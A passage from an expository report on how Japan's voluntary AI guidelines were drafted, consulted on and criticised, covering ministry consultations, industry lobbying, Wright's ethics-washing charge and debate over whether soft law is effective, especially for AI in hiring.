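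Such audits would provide some of what voluntary guidance lacks, above all a check by someone other than the company. An auditor could confirm only that a hiring tool's results fell within set limits and met a definition of fairness chosen by the auditor and management, which would not prove that the tool was fair. The group also ran into a problem that had come up in the Risk Chain Model, which is that an employer cannot find out whether an applicant it rejected would have been suitable.

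METI's Governance Guidelines again appear only in a footnote, as a Japanese example in a discussion of interoperability. MIC and METI had not yet published the draft of the merged guidelines.

### Little direct comment since the merger

Ema held three panel seats during the merger, yet she seems to have published no review of version 1.0 or of the later versions. The University of Tokyo lists two books by her, from 2019 and 2021, both too early to cover these versions. The Japan Deep Learning Association, on whose board she sits, took part in the public consultation in early 2024, according to MIC and METI's summary of the responses. There is no sign that Ema wrote its comments. She may have preferred to raise any objections inside the panels.

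Her most relevant publication since then is about a different voluntary scheme. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, organisations can answer 39 questions about how they manage AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. By November 2025, 24 organisations had answered, nine of them Japanese. In *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) advise organisations to put honesty before perfection. They say a company that has not taken a measure should say so and explain why or give a timetable, rather than leave the answer blank.

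The handbook presents the lack of an audit requirement as an advantage for small firms. That is reasonable if the aim is to get more firms to report, but it is in some tension with Ema's work on audits two years earlier. Without an audit, readers have to trust a company to be honest about its own failings. They also can't easily compare its statements over time, because the OECD's site no longer shows the old report once a company files a new one. Ema and colleagues want the OECD to keep earlier versions and show what has changed.

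The handbook also lists benefits of reporting, such as greater trust from clients and clearer responsibilities inside the company. These come from interviews with companies that had already chosen to report and were probably the most likely to see some benefit. The handbook mentions Japan's own guidelines only in a brief remark that the government plans to align them with the Hiroshima framework.

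## How companies, the public and scholars received the guidelines

Companies have mostly welcomed the guidelines as an alternative to law, while pressing the ministries to soften the wording. Many artists, publishers and individuals wanted firmer rules, especially on training data. Scholars disagree about how much voluntary guidance can achieve.

Consultations show what people asked for, but only those who care enough to write take part. Interviews help explain how a committee arrived at its text. Only surveys or inspections could show whether companies follow the guidelines, and few results have been published.

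### The 2017 draft and the fear of regulation

MIC's officials set out their plans for the AI R&D Guidelines in December 2016 and took comments until 31 January 2017. MIC's issues paper proposed defining "developer" very broadly, to include anyone who researched AI, anyone who combined several AI systems into one, and companies running services on AI they had built. The same principles would have applied to a university laboratory and an online service. The officials also asked how to make the principles effective, so a researcher could reasonably have seen the plan as a first step towards regulation.

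The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2017 (Draft)* (2017) contains a section on the direction of the guidelines in light of the comments, and an annex of replies. MIC addressed the fear of regulation in the guidelines themselves. James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) quotes the introduction, which says it is "NOT appropriate" to treat the guidelines as aimed at regulation. The capitalised "NOT" suggests that MIC had met this objection more than once. MIC called the guidelines "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law", promised not to hinder research or put excessive burdens on developers, and left detailed rules to separate discussions in each field.

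That answered the worry that the guidelines would be legally binding, but it did less to reassure companies that expected clients or officials to treat them as compulsory anyway.

A panel member who helped draft MIC's principles told Wright that some computer scientists on the panel thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. The drafters chose abstract wording that both sides could accept.

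Hiroshi Maruyama, chief strategy officer of Preferred Networks, dropped off MIC's roster. MIC's summary of a joint meeting on 20 July 2017, eight days before the draft came out, lists stand-ins for the members from IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hitachi, but nobody from Preferred Networks. These records are consistent with the company withdrawing from the panel, but they don't establish that it did, or that it left in protest.

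The company's own views are clearer in an opinion it sent in May 2018 to the council drafting the Social Principles. Preferred Networks pointed out that the research called "AI" keeps changing. Symbol processing and search were once called AI and are now ordinary computing, and the company expected the same to happen to deep learning. It said that if the council meant intelligent information systems in general, it had to specify which ones, because the arguments would differ greatly. This is a good objection to any general guideline on AI. A member of the AI Strategy Council, probably Ema, made a similar point in November 2023.

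### The 2024 consultation

The consultation on the merged guidelines ran for 31 days from 20 January 2024. MIC and METI received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. They grouped similar comments and named the organisations at the end of each group, but did not say how many people held each view, so the totals do not show how opinion was divided.

Many organisations backed soft law, including Google, Microsoft Japan, SoftBank and an association of consumer advisers, largely for the reasons the ministries gave. But businesses also wanted more certainty, and asked what counts as an "advanced AI system", how much information they had to disclose and which uses were high-risk. The ministries often replied that the answer depended on the model and the service. It is hard for guidelines to be flexible and also give precise answers, and these mostly stayed flexible.

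Copyright was the other big theme. Some people wanted the government to ban training on works without permission, require payment or let creators opt out. Anti-piracy groups cited an estimate that manga piracy sites caused about 381.8 billion yen of damage in 2023. The ministries left copyright to a separate government committee and added a note about its work. Individuals disagreed, though. Some thought AI could help aspiring manga artists who had no assistants, and others complained that people who used it faced abuse online.

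The ministries' most common reply by far was that they would bear the opinion in mind for future revisions. The table lists some of the more specific requests. JEITA is the electronics industry's association, and Keidanren is a large business federation.

| Request | Listed under | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop calling the use of AI to improve society a "duty" of business | JEITA, the AI Governance Association and four others | Changed: businesses should be "conscious" of using AI in this way |
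| Make clear that AI does not always need human judgement | JEITA, Keidanren, Microsoft Japan, SAS | Refused: businesses should consider whether they need it |
| Tell people about the drawbacks of an AI system | Individuals | Changed: businesses should explain risks as well as advantages |
| Cover people outside business who may suffer losses | Two organisations and individuals | Refused, but the ministries added that the text covers what businesses should do for them |
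| Add a duty to try to preserve jobs | NAFCA, an anime and film association | Noted, with a reference to the passage on retraining |
| Rule out training on known pirate copies | Publishers' and lawyers' groups | Noted |

Companies had an advantage because they often proposed exact wording. Many individuals objected to generative AI itself, so no edit to the guidelines could have satisfied them.

The draft told businesses to set up a contact point for questions about their AI. After a request listed under Google, JEITA and Keidanren, the ministries added "within reason". The draft also told businesses to make the results known to those concerned when they used AI output in a decision. The ministries changed this to providing information within a reasonable range. These edits directly affect job applicants because they give employers more room to withhold explanations.

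By contrast, the Osaka branch of the Buraku Liberation League, which represents people from communities that Japan once treated as outcastes, was worried about companies using AI in recruitment. It asked for a way to demand disclosure and an explanation from them. One individual also objected that an example of AI handling job interviews was much too risky. The ministries only noted both comments. The notice and explanation in later versions partly meet the League's request, but they remain voluntary.

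### What BSA asked for

BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected mainly to duties it thought fell on the wrong company. It wanted the provision on finding and fixing misuse after a system's release to apply to the organisations using the system, because the developer may be unable to act. BSA supported keeping records of where data came from and how a system makes decisions, but opposed having to publish them unconditionally. MIC and METI replied that the guidelines did not require unconditional publication.

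BSA also asked the ministries to remove the suggestion of external audits. Workday, which sells personnel software, argued against the audits at greater length, saying that there were no agreed technical standards for auditing AI and no professional standards for auditors, and that companies should do impact assessments instead. Ema and her colleagues had described much the same gaps in 2023, but they recommended building an audit system. An impact assessment is more practical in the short run, but it is a weaker check because a company can carry it out on its own product.

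The industry proposal was stricter than the draft on high-risk uses. A comment listed under BSA and the AI Governance Association called for the guidelines to define such uses, including systems that decide whether someone is eligible for a job, a loan or housing. Organisations developing or deploying these systems would do an impact assessment and state publicly that they had done so.

None of the points listed under BSA's name alone led to a change. In version 1.2, MIC and METI did add the European Union's list of high-risk uses as reference material, but there is no sign that BSA prompted this.

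### The ministries' survey of businesses

MIC and METI also surveyed businesses, partly on how much they use the guidelines, and drew on the answers when planning version 1.2. The text of their March 2026 paper gives no sample size or percentages, so readers cannot tell from it what share of companies follow the guidelines. Even a high figure for "use" would not necessarily show that companies follow them, since a company might count reading the checklist once.

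The paper lists seven areas of change, and the ministries credit businesses as a source for one of them, the update to the material on AI governance. The ministries added accounts of how IBM and Amazon Web Services manage AI, and updated those for NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data. These accounts show that some large companies have committees and procedures for AI, but they are poor evidence about ordinary companies, which have fewer staff and less reason to advertise their methods.

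### Wright's charge of ethics-washing

Wright argues that Japan's AI principles amount to ethics-washing, a show of ethics that helps delay regulation. He read official documents from 2014 to 2023 and, in 2021, interviewed three members of the committees behind the principles for about an hour each.

He begins with a scandal over the cover of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal, which showed a robot maid drawn as a young woman with a broom. After a public outcry over sexism, Ema successfully lobbied the society to set up an ethics committee. The committee's 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism or gender discrimination. Its chair wrote that they expressed "what is obvious", that the organization does research for the benefit of society.

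Wright sees the same pattern in government, where officials treat ethics as something to deal with after engineers have developed a technology. He says they value the principles because these raise Japan's standing abroad and their own ministry's standing at home. They also place the risks in an imagined future, which draws attention away from discrimination today. He cites Ema's figure for the small share of women on the council that wrote the Social Principles.

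The interviews support the second point best. A member of that council recalled a proposal to rule out military uses of AI, in line with the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. Most other members hesitated because the proposal was so political, and the council dropped it to make international agreement easier. Another interviewee said that MIC spoke of an "AI network society" because it was competing with two other ministries for control of AI policy. All three interviewees believed the Japanese texts had influenced the OECD's principles, though committee members are not neutral judges of that.

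The wider charge is harder to prove, because three interviews cannot establish why several ministries acted as they did over nine years. Vague wording may have been a way to avoid regulation, but it was also how the drafters got computer scientists and lawyers to agree. Wright also does not measure what companies did with the principles, so his claim that they help perpetuate inequality is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

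Wright's article came out in November 2023, a month before the draft of the merged guidelines, and his account of METI's work ends with its 2021 reports. His complaint that the principles lacked practical means of implementation fits MIC's texts better than METI's later worked examples. The merged guidelines also cover present harms, including unfair hiring. His criticism about enforcement still holds, because the merged guidelines have none.

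### Whether voluntary guidelines work

The best defence of soft law is that it can change quickly and that Japanese companies tend to follow it. Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University makes this case in *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS with support from the Japanese government. Ichikawa argues that rigid laws would hold back innovation, and that most Japanese businesses accept official norms as part of their relationship with government. Japan does change the law where the dangers are already clear, as it has for self-driving vehicles.

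Ichikawa also acknowledges that guidelines mainly reduce accidental harm by large companies, that they often fail to reach small and medium-sized ones, and that malicious actors will ignore them. CSIS also describes Japan's strategy as aimed more at making different countries' rules work together than at reducing risks at home. That description is close to Wright's argument about reputation, although it comes from a defender of the policy.

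In a review in the journal *Risk Sciences*, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo argue that voluntary guidance can bind companies in Japan because ministries have long steered them through recommendations, companies care about compliance and their reputations, and organised business works closely with officials. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026) summarises the review.

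One commenter in the 2024 consultation wrote that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as compulsory in practice, while foreign ones tend to see no obligation, which puts the Japanese companies at a disadvantage. If that is right, the guidelines have real force, but mainly on Japanese companies. For example, a Japanese employer might tell applicants about its hiring tool while the foreign vendor neglects to document it.

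Wang and Yokoyama focus on the AI Promotion Act and whether people use AI at all. They found that personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act and that more companies tried it, but small firms did not catch up with large ones in deploying it. Small firms lack money, technical staff and managers with the authority to reorganise work. The same shortages would make it hard for them to carry out risk assessments and keep records, though the review does not study compliance.

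The two researchers also warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, severe events. A company can have a good record for years without having prepared for one. They add that writing the promotion of AI into law may make it harder to regulate later, although the government can adjust its policy in its yearly plan without amending the Act.

Businesses have not welcomed every new piece of soft law either. In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, commented on a separate draft code on generative AI and intellectual property, which would have companies follow each principle or explain why they did not. The federation asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on and what would count as an adequate explanation. It also asked that companies be allowed to use their existing corporate reports instead of a new format. Its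 members evidently expected the code to create work for them even though it carried no penalties.

Voluntary guidelines probably influence large Japanese companies with reputations to protect. The case is much weaker for small firms, foreign suppliers and anyone acting in bad faith. Nobody in this dispute has produced figures even on how many employers tell applicants that they are using AI.
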